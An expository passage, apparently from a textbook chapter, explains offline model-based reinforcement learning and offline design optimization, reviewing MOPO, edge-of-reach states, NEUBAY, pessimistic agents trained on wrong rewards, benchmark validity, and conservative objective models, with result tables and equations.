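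Yu and colleagues also tested whether MOPO could learn a task that was not demonstrated in the data. They took records of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO's policy scored 4,017. None of the methods without a world model beat the best recorded episode. A four-legged robot that had only run straight ahead learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees, and again scored higher than any recorded episode. At 45 degrees it scored somewhat below the best recorded episode, and at 60 and 90 degrees it failed.

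MOPO did less well in a simulation of HIV treatment, where the policy sets the doses of two drugs. It scored 13,485, compared with 11,709 for BEAR and 15,986 for the best recorded attempt. An agent that could interact with the simulator during training scored 25,716.

Removing the penalty ruined performance on both new robot tasks. The jumping score fell to an average of −981 and varied greatly between runs, and the score for running at an angle fell from 2,531 to 19. But on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the return was about 6,400 with or without the penalty. Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the model's true error, which they could compute in the simulator. It raised the return on the HalfCheetah data to 6,984 but did slightly worse than the usual estimate on the jumping task.

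### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties work by compensating for errors in the world model, a more accurate model should make them less necessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure. With no model uncertainty, the penalties of MOPO and similar methods are all zero, so these methods become identical. The table compares MOBILE, a later and stronger method of the same kind, with RAVL, the method the paper proposes.

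| Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Average of 9 datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 96.0 |

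The cause is the short rollouts. To keep prediction errors from building up, MOPO and its successors simulate only a few steps at a time, usually one or five, and use the Q-function to estimate all later rewards. Suppose a robot moves at most one metre per step along a corridor, the data cover the first 10 metres, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can then reach the 15-metre mark only on the last step of a rollout. The update for the 14-metre mark uses the estimated value at 15 metres, but no rollout includes an action taken there, so nothing corrects that estimate.

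Sims and colleagues call such places *edge-of-reach* states, meaning that some policy can reach them on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach them earlier. If the Q-function values the 15-metre mark at 1,000 when its true value is 10, bootstrapping carries the error back to the 10-metre mark, where it adds about 940 at a discount factor of 0.99. The policy then heads for the 15-metre mark, and more rollouts only repeat the mistake. This is the same problem as the unrecorded stairs in ordinary Q-learning, except that here whole states go untested instead of single actions.

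A small task where an agent moves around a two-dimensional plane confirmed the mechanism. With exact dynamics and 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task, the value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent visited in training, solved the problem.

They also checked whether errors in the learned model could explain the runaway values on D4RL. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the average reward per step was 3.96 in both the learned model and the true simulator. The value estimates exceeded 10 billion, which would have required rewards of about 100 million per step.

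Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties helped largely by accident. The model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so a penalty on model uncertainty discourages the policy from visiting those states. MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately with a direct measure of uncertainty about the values, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets. Engineers who improve the model may therefore weaken the protection without noticing, because the penalty shrinks while the untested values remain.

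RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty for model uncertainty and trains an ensemble of Q-functions, usually ten, using the lowest of their estimates in each update. This method comes from EDAC, which learns from recorded actions and so penalizes actions unlike them. Because RAVL learns from the current policy's rollouts, it mainly penalizes states where those rollouts end, which leaves the policy freer to depart from recorded behaviour. With learned models, RAVL averages 77 on the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE.

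The experiment with the true simulator kept the rollouts short, although anyone with a perfect model could run them to the end of the task and avoid the problem. The argument also applies less to MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it, with rollouts of 400 or 500 steps, the full length of their tasks. This may partly explain why MOReL beat MOPO on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah, where switching to the true simulator did the least damage. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether rollout length contributed to the difference.

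Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate over short rollouts on the main D4RL tasks. Model errors can still matter on other tasks. When Sims and colleagues trained agents from camera images, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty alongside the ensemble of Q-functions because the penalty improved the results.

### NEUBAY: averaging over possible worlds

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether a penalty is needed at all. Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), treats the true environment as one of many that could have produced the data. Pessimistic methods look for the policy with the best result in the worst of these environments. NEUBAY looks for the policy with the best average result:

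$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $P(m\mid D)$, the *posterior*, gives the probability of each world model $m$ after seeing the dataset $D$. In practice, an ensemble of 100 networks stands in for the posterior.

Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy has a memory of the states, actions and rewards so far. The agent therefore trains in many slightly different simulated environments and learns to infer from experience which kind it is in. After deployment, it does the same in the real environment, where its weights stay fixed but its actions depend on what has happened since the start.

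Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit that lasts 100 pulls. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. The data contain many pulls of this arm and none of the second. The ensemble's predictions for the second arm vary about ten times as much as those for the first, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always chooses the first arm and earns about 50. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm for a while, then settles on whichever arm seems better.

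Suppose an agent pulls the second arm ten times and keeps pulling it only if it pays at least six times. If the second arm's true probability of paying is 0.9, the agent earns about 90. If it is 0.1, the agent earns about 46, or 4 less than the cautious agent. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the agent earns about 60 on average. The gain over the cautious agent comes entirely from learning during use. With only one pull, both arms would be worth 0.5 on average, so trying the second would bring no benefit.

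The result depends on what the agent assumes about the second arm before trying it. The data contain no information about that arm, so the spread of the ensemble's predictions comes from the networks' design and random starting weights. If all the networks happened to predict a low reward, the agent would have no reason to explore.

### Why NEUBAY needs long rollouts

Without a penalty, NEUBAY has to prevent runaway values in another way. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimated value of the first action becomes

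$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q_H,$$

where $\hat r_{j+1}$ is an imagined reward and $Q_H$ is the estimated value at the end of the rollout. At a discount factor of 0.99, an error in $Q_H$ keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Long rollouts thus reduce the dependence on untested values but increase the dependence on the world model.

Two changes keep the model usable for that long. The first, layer normalization, rescales the network's internal features at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without it, predicted states in the researchers' HalfCheetah test began to diverge after about ten steps. The second, a cut-off, ends the rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. This resembles MOReL's threshold, but the agent receives no negative reward and the Q-function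 still estimates the rewards that would have followed. NEUBAY therefore puts some limit on where it uses its model, even though it doesn't lower the value of uncertain choices.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000. Stricter cut-offs hurt performance. When rollouts ended at any disagreement above the dataset's 90th percentile, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets for running robots fell from 80 to 23. The value estimates also became far too high, which supports Sims and colleagues' account of short rollouts.

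### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY set new best average scores on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. On Walker2d's medium data, it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4. With data partly generated by an imitation policy, it raised the score for a robot hand twirling a pen from 74.1 to 91.3. Its averages over whole collections were below those of the best conservative method with a world model:

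| Collection | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, running robots with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset in the true simulator, as most of their competitors did.

Only part of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting after deployment. A version without memory, which cannot adapt, scored 76 on D4RL's running-robot tasks, compared with 80 for the full method, and it scored slightly higher than the full method on NeoRL. But in the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, removing memory reduced the average score from 43 to 1.

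### When each approach wins

NEUBAY did best on medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage of behaviour, where it was among the best methods in 5 of 7 cases. On low-quality data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour often has little value, it was among the best in 5 of 11. It did worst on narrow, medium-quality data, such as records from a single partly trained policy, where it was among the best in 3 of 15.

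Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct comparison, because the rest of the method stays the same. On D4RL's running robots, a small penalty left the average score at about 80, and the largest reduced it to 57. The effect varied widely between datasets, and the best penalty size also varied. On Hopper's medium data, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on 6 of the 8 low-quality datasets tested.

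The choice between MOReL's halting state and MOPO's penalty depends on how harmful a wrong prediction could be. A penalty makes sense if the agent can recover from a bad step and the uncertainty estimate roughly matches the size of the error. A halting state is safer if a single bad step could do more harm than any plausible penalty would reflect, but it also rules out good routes that cross a small gap in the data.

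NEUBAY also needs to be able to try an unfamiliar option and then go back. In the two-armed bandit, a bad pull costs at most one payment, and the first arm is still available afterwards. Suppose instead that the second arm has a 10% chance of permanently breaking the machine on the first pull. The simple exploring rule would still earn about 54 on average, compared with 50 for the cautious agent, so an agent that maximizes the average would accept the risk. But calculating that average requires knowing that the risk is 10%, which an agent can't learn from a dataset with no pulls of the second arm.

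A policy that gives a patient a fatal drug dose cannot use what it learns to treat that patient differently. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. A penalty can still be too small, as it was in the rug example, so where one mistake is irreversible, it is safer to rule out the unfamiliar action or leave the decision to a trusted mentor.

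## Offline agents trained on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones and found that conservative agents often behaved well anyway. The wrong rewards were zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed, which an agent would maximize by doing the task as badly as possible.

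The team trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. They train the Q-function to rate the current policy as low as the recorded data allow, and train the policy to score well even so. The team also tested CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which imitates recorded sequences that earned a given total reward. These are some of ATAC's D4RL scores:

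| Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
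| Average of 15 datasets | 52.6 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 59.4 |

Even with negated rewards, ATAC and PSPI both did better on average than imitation, with PSPI averaging 59. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average and episodes under imitation lasted 541, but ATAC with any of the wrong rewards stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

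Staying upright is only part of the task, though. Hopper's true reward is one point for each step upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 31. On the medium-replay data with negated rewards, PSPI stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, so it probably barely moved forward. With the true reward, it also stayed upright throughout but scored 101.

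### Deleted falls and tuned settings

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded steps in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. Standard algorithms treat a fall as the end of the episode, with no reward afterwards, so if the remaining rewards are negative, the best plan is to fall at once. Without falls in the data, a pessimistic agent avoids falling because it is unfamiliar. The agents received no reward for staying upright, but deleting the falls relied on a human judgment that falling is a failure.

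The deletion also explains much of the poor performance of CQL and IQL, which averaged 40 and 42 with negated rewards, below imitation. Li and colleagues ran a control that kept the true rewards but deleted the falls. On the ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets, CQL's average dropped from 73 to 21, below the 40 it scored on them with negated rewards. IQL's dropped from 71 to 33, while ATAC's barely changed. The researchers suspected that the value estimates of CQL and IQL become less stable when the data don't mark where episodes end.

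For every algorithm except the decision transformer, the team also tried up to four settings for each dataset and kind of reward, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator, a choice that someone with only the wrong reward could not have made.

### How staying within the data can replace a reward

Bootstrapping passes a pessimistic agent's low values for unfamiliar actions back to the earlier actions that lead to them. If the penalty outweighs any gain under the wrong reward, the agent in effect looks for the highest recorded reward among policies that stay within the data for the long run. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They proved that several algorithms have it when sufficiently pessimistic, including MOReL and a version of MOPO with a large enough penalty.

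They illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step before the agent has the key. The dataset has 100 identical episodes in which the agent reaches the key and stays there until the 20-step limit, and another 400 whose recordings stop when the agent touches lava. Imitation copies the more common route and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true rewards and all three wrong ones.

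With negated rewards, the route to the key is worth −0.92, while touching the lava gives a reward of 1. But the data don't show what happens after that. If the algorithm assigns a value of −20 to any state with no recorded continuation, the lava route is worth about −19, so the agent goes to the key.

Now suppose the algorithm and rewards were the same, but the recording had continued with the agent standing in the lava until the time limit. Both routes would stay within the data, and the agent trained on negated rewards would now walk into the lava. An agent trained on zero rewards would do the same, because the lava route has four times as many records and therefore a smaller uncertainty penalty.

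The original grid also shows why a pessimistic agent can beat an imitating agent. The imitating agent chooses actions that are common in the data, even if they lead to a place where the data end. The pessimistic agent takes later steps into account.

### What the data must look like

Li and colleagues call a dataset *positively biased* if staying within it is enough to ensure good behaviour, whichever of the wrong rewards the agent maximizes. Let $J$ be the true return and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The condition is

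$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\varepsilon+O(\delta)$$

for every wrong reward under consideration and every policy $\pi$ that nearly solves the constrained problem. "Nearly" means that $\pi$ comes within $\delta$ of the best wrong-reward return available inside the data, and that its expected number of steps outside the data, with later steps discounted, is at most $\delta$. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger the bias. In the original grid, the only way to stay within the data for 20 steps is to reach the key, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. In the altered grid, the negated reward selects the lava route, and $\varepsilon$ is about 2, roughly the whole difference between success and failure.

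If the data also cover the best policy, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm with enough data falls short of that policy by little more than $\varepsilon$. This is consistent with the earlier example of the instrument that reads too high, where both materials had plenty of measurements. Choosing either material stayed within the data, so the choice depended on the wrong labels.

Data from an optimal policy always meet the condition, because any departure from that policy's behaviour takes the agent outside the data. This explains the high scores on expert datasets. Data from an expert who occasionally makes a terrible choice may not meet it, because the data include that choice. Mediocre data can meet it if someone stops each recording before the agent does anything it can't recover from. Longer episodes are then better, as in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

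HalfCheetah has no such pattern, because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The medium-expert data includes both mediocre and excellent runs, so an agent can stay within the data without performing well. On that data, ATAC scored between 41 and 46 with wrong rewards, compared with 92 with the true reward.

More varied data can similarly help an agent when the reward is right and hurt it when the reward is wrong. Moving from Hopper's medium data to its more varied medium-replay data raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 85 to 102 and lowered its score with negated rewards from 92 to 48.

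### Opposite results with robot arms

Li and colleagues also ran tests on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated problems for a robot arm. Each dataset had 10 attempts by a competent scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with noise added. ATAC's average success rate on new goals was 73% with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones. Imitation also reached 71%, so the true rewards helped very little.

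The way episodes ended also helped here. The researchers marked success as a final state where the agent could remain, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They note that without this change, Meta-World data generally have no positive bias, because successes and failures last equally long.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the wrong-reward test on new Meta-World data and got the opposite result. Their main datasets are medium-replay datasets, recorded until the training agents succeeded about half the time. Across eight tasks, IQL succeeded 86% of the time with true rewards, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated rewards.

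The earlier study also included IQL. When trained with negated rewards, IQL opened a drawer 52% of the time using Li and colleagues' data and never using Choi and colleagues' data. With zero rewards, it closed a box 54% of the time using Li and colleagues' data and 0.5% of the time using Choi and colleagues' data. The datasets differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that the protection can disappear even when the task and algorithm stay the same.

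### When the objective is hard to write down

These results may help when nobody can state the objective precisely. Li and colleagues call pessimistic offline learning doubly robust because it can succeed if either the rewards are correct or the data are positively biased. They suggest that a system might learn to avoid hateful speech or harm to patients without anyone collecting examples of either.

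They tested a version of this idea on 16 datasets from an offline version of Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that assign a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest, using the ordinary rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets. Specialized methods learned from safe and unsafe data together, and the best of them for each dataset stayed within the limit on 7. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Deleting unsafe steps doesn't guarantee safe behaviour if the remaining data don't contain a complete safe way to do the task, or if the algorithm fails to find it.

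The same mechanism preserves flaws in the data. If past decisions discriminated against some group, an agent that keeps to those decisions will tend to discriminate too, and Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with a better reward may not easily correct this. In the altered grid, a correct reward still leads the agent to the key because the data include that route. If all 500 episodes had ended with the agent standing in the lava, a strongly pessimistic agent would go there even with the correct reward.

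When the reward is less wrong, the condition on the data can be weaker. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies rewards that correlate with the true one under some base policy but become misleading when an agent optimizes them. In its traffic simulation, the optimized policy stops cars on a motorway on-ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proves a lower bound on how much a policy improves the true reward, and the bound is higher for policies that avoid situations the base policy rarely meets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the resulting method as keeping the agent closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker. This result is more relevant to a designer whose reward is roughly right. It can't explain Li and colleagues' findings, because a zero or negated reward has no positive correlation with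 the true one.

### What a benchmark score measures

If an agent can score 92 with a negated reward, a score of 85 with the true reward is weak evidence that it learned from the reward. Before Li and colleagues explained this problem, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that many D4RL tasks need no informative reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown gave a fuller account in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They used advantage-weighted regression, a form of weighted imitation. On HalfCheetah's medium data, its return was 4,096 with true rewards and 3,898 with zero rewards. In a medium-sized maze, where the data record movement between random points, its return fell from 135 with true rewards to 35 with zero rewards, below the 45 of a random policy.

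Shin and colleagues point out that this algorithm becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero. This explains their HalfCheetah result, but not why some agents trained on wrong rewards do much better than imitation, as ATAC did on Hopper.

Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well as true ones. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst of the three wrong-reward scores. A high value means the task is a poor test of whether an algorithm can use rewards. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data.

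This matters especially for research on learning rewards from human preferences, where a poor reward model can look good if the policy barely depends on it. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) still used D4RL tasks to test a reward-learning method, with up to 40% of the preference labels flipped. Good policy scores could come partly from the offline dataset rather than the learned rewards. The paper also measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones, which does not depend on the policy.

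On Choi and colleagues' replay data, policy scores reveal when a reward model is bad. In a task where the arm presses a button from above, IQL succeeded 88% of the time with true rewards. With rewards that a standard method had learned from 1,000 comparisons, it succeeded 9% of the time, slightly less often than with a reward of zero for every step.

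## Conservative objective models: designing from past experiments

Designing a protein, a material or a robot's body involves one decision instead of a sequence. The data are past designs and their measured scores, and the goal is to find a design that would score higher than any of them. There is no bootstrapping, so the danger comes entirely from searching a model for the design with the highest predicted score.

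Most conceivable designs are useless. For example, a variant of the green fluorescent protein (GFP) is a chain of 237 amino acids. With 20 options at each position, there are about $10^{308}$ possible chains, and hardly any of them would glow. Gradient ascent follows the model's slope even when it leads out of the small region of workable designs.

Suppose a company has tested brackets with thicknesses spread evenly between 2 and 8 mm. A bracket's score equals its thickness in millimetres, up to 10 mm. Thicker brackets don't fit the machine and score 0, but the data contain none of these. A straight line with a slope of 1 fits the data perfectly. Starting from the 8 mm bracket with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent on this line adds 0.1 mm per step. After 20 steps it reaches 10 mm, the best possible bracket. After 50 steps it reaches 13 mm, where the predicted score is 13 and the true score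 is 0.

### Training the model against the search

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model against the same kind of search that will later use it. In each round of training, their program takes recorded designs and moves each one 50 gradient steps uphill on the current model. It then adjusts the model to lower its predictions for the designs at the end of these climbs, raise its predictions for the recorded designs, and fit the measured scores. Conservative objective models (COMs) minimize

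$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the model, $D$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is the distribution of designs that the climbs reach. This is CQL's loss with designs in place of actions and measured scores in place of Bellman targets. Because the model changes during training, the program has to generate new climbs in every round.

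As in CQL, the program can adjust the weight $\alpha$ automatically, here to satisfy the constraint

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\le\tau.$$

Trabucco and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set $\tau$ to 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for sequences such as DNA. For continuous designs, a climb may raise the prediction by half a standard deviation on average. They use the same value for every task of a given type instead of tuning it for each task.

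The final search starts from the best recorded design, takes 50 steps of the same kind, and returns the design it reaches.

In the bracket example, a line with slope $w$ moves each bracket by $5w$ mm over 50 steps and raises its prediction by $5w^2$. If that increase is limited to 0.5 and the scores aren't rescaled, the slope falls from 1 to 0.32. The final search then stops at 9.6 mm, a real improvement on 8 mm. The model predicts a score of only 6.4 there, and its prediction for the 8 mm bracket, 5.9, is also too low. A neural network would lose less accuracy because it can fit a curve. But a search of 100 steps instead of 50 would reach 11.2 mm, where the model predicts 6.9 and the bracket doesn't fit.

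### A guarantee tied to one search

Trabucco and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the model doesn't overestimate the designs reached by the climbs on average:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\le\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[f(x)\big],$$

where $f$ is the true score. The model can still overrate individual designs. In the bracket example, the average prediction after 50 steps is 5.5 and the average true score is 6.6, but the bracket that started at 2 mm ends at 3.6 mm with a prediction of 4.6.

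The proof applies to an idealized, extremely wide network and assumes the true score changes gradually as the design changes. The bracket's sudden drop at 10 mm breaks that assumption, and so do many real problems. For example, Kim and colleagues note that changing a single amino acid can abruptly change a protein's properties. The theorem also doesn't give the required size of $\alpha$, which in practice depends on the chosen $\tau$.

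The guarantee covers only designs near the data that this particular search reaches. More steps, larger steps or an evolutionary algorithm that makes big jumps could find designs whose predictions the training never lowered. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize COMs because the climbs cover only a local part of the unfamiliar region. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on the search, limits how much the model's predictions can change when its weights change slightly. Adding it to existing methods improved results by up to 9.6%.

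When Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of search steps, COMs' designs stayed good, while an ordinary model did well at a hand-picked number and soon got worse. This doesn't show that COMs would work with a different kind of optimizer, so an engineer who switches to a stronger one should retrain the model against it.

### Results on Design-Bench

The tests came from *Design-Bench*, a collection of offline design tasks. It usually hides the best designs from the optimizer, so that there is something left to find. These are the seven tasks that Trabucco and colleagues used:

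| Task | What the optimizer chooses | Designs in the data | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 chemical elements | 17,010 | Random forest |
| Ant | 60 body dimensions of a four-legged robot | 10,004 | Simulator |
| D'Kitty | 56 body dimensions of another such robot | 10,004 | Simulator |
| Hopper controller | 5,126 weights of a neural network policy | 3,200 | Simulator |
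| GFP | A protein of 237 amino acids | 5,000 | Neural network |
| TF Bind 8 | A DNA sequence of 8 letters | 32,898 | Complete table of measurements |
| UTR | A DNA sequence of 50 letters | 140,000 | Neural network |

A score of 1 corresponds to the best design in the full dataset, including the hidden part. Each method proposes 128 designs and is scored on the best one.

COMs and an older method, model inversion networks, were each within one standard deviation of the top score on four of the seven tasks. COMs had the highest average score, 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary models. About half of this lead comes from the Hopper controller, where COMs scored about 1.3 times as high as the best earlier method, and most of the rest comes from Ant. On the three sequence tasks, the ensemble of ordinary models scored slightly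 higher than COMs on average.

COMs were also the only method whose best proposal beat the best recorded design on every task. Their typical proposals were less impressive. This table gives the median score of the 128 designs for the six tasks with complete figures:

| Task | Best recorded design | Ordinary model, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
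| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

Conservative training helped most on the three robot tasks, where the ordinary search mostly produced bad designs. It made results somewhat worse on Superconductor and TF Bind 8, where moving further from the data led to better designs. On three of the six tasks, the median COMs design was worse than the best design already in the table.

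Reporting the best of 128 designs makes sense for a laboratory that can test 128 proteins at once and discard the failures. But it also means that a method can score well even if the other 127 designs fail. For someone who can build only one aircraft, the median is more relevant, although the model's top-ranked design may be better or worse than the median.

### When another model does the scoring

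For Superconductor, GFP and UTR, the benchmark can't measure a newly proposed design, so another learned model supplies its "true" score. That model was trained on the full dataset, including the good designs hidden from the optimizer. On held-out data, the rank correlation between its scores and the measured values is 0.85 for GFP and 0.86 for UTR. But accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee accuracy on unusual designs, and if the scoring model and the optimizer's model both overrate the same design, the benchmark counts the error as a success.

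The random forest used for superconductors has a different limitation. It predicts by averaging recorded temperatures, so it can't predict a temperature above the highest one in its own training data, even for a material that really exceeds it.

On GFP, eight of the ten methods that Trabucco and colleagues compared scored either 0.864 or 0.865, so the task barely distinguishes between them. On UTR, the scoring model's predictions differed so much from the measurements that the researchers replaced the measurements in the training data with those predictions. This made the training data consistent with the scoring model, but the task now tests whether a method can optimize a neural network's output, which is easier to check than the real behaviour of DNA but less informative.

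### Learning from designs that failed

*Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) adapted COMs to the design of specialized computer chips. Ten settings, such as the number of cores and the size of each memory, give about 453 million possible chips. Many are infeasible, because the chip can't be built or the software won't compile for it, and these are hard to identify without running a simulator.

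The PRIME method learns from at most 8,000 feasible chips, deliberately chosen as the slowest from a random sample. The aim is a low running time, so the signs are reversed. PRIME searches for chips that the model rates too favourably and raises their predicted running times. It also raises the predictions for recorded chips that turned out to be infeasible, which COMs would have left out. These recorded failures provide information about which chips are infeasible that the search alone does not. In the bracket example, a note that an 11 mm bracket didn't fit would help in the same way.

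Kumar and colleagues simulate the 256 chips that PRIME proposes and keep the best. For single applications, that chip was on average 2.46 times as good as the best chip in the data and 1.54 times as good as the best result from methods that could query the simulator during their search. PRIME achieved this even though it had to learn from poor chips, while the other methods could choose which chips to test. They allowed every method the same number of feasible chips, and PRIME needed only 7% of the simulation time.

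PRIME can also reuse its data across applications. A version that receives a description of each application designed one chip for nine applications, and that chip performed 1.38 times as well as those from the simulator-driven methods. For applications missing from its training data, its chips were 1.26 times as good on average, without retraining. All these comparisons took place in simulation.

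### Generating designs instead of penalizing them

Other methods control the search with a generative model, which learns to produce new designs similar to the recorded ones. Kim and colleagues describe the goal as sampling from

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the desired score. The factor $p(x)$ is high for designs that resemble the data, and $p(y\mid x)$ is high for designs that the model expects to reach the score.

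Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) estimates the two factors separately. It samples designs from the generative model, gives more weight to those with high predicted scores, retrains the generator on the weighted sample and repeats. The weights also favour designs that the original generator was likely to produce, which keeps the search near the data. The method depends on a good generator. On the Hopper controller, CbAS had to learn from 3,200 examples which combinations of 5,126 network weights are sensible, and its best proposal scored 0.14, compared with 1 for the best recorded design.

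Model inversion networks (MINs) learn the reverse mapping, from a score to designs that would achieve it. The user then asks for a high score. If that score is higher than any in the data, the network has to extrapolate, just as an ordinary model does when it predicts the score of an unfamiliar design.

COMs need no separate generator, but Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, show that they contain one implicitly. Minimizing the COMs loss is nearly the same as maximizing

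$$\log p(y\mid x)+\alpha\log p(x),\qquad p(x)\propto e^{\hat f(x)}.$$

The single output $\hat f(x)$ therefore has to represent both how good a design is and how common such designs are in the data. The two can conflict because an excellent design may be rare.

Beckham and Pal tested this on a spiral, where valid designs lie on the curve and scores rise towards the centre, which is not on the curve. With plain gradient ascent, COMs produced very similar designs. Adding random noise to each step made the designs more varied, but the researchers struggled to find a value of $\alpha$ that put them both on the spiral and near its centre. Using one network for validity and another for the score solved the problem.

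The version with separate networks succeeded with an equally long final search of 50,000 steps, which supports their view that sharing one network was the main cause of the failure. The gap between the search length and the 100-step climbs used in training is therefore a less likely explanation.

### What a fixed dataset can teach

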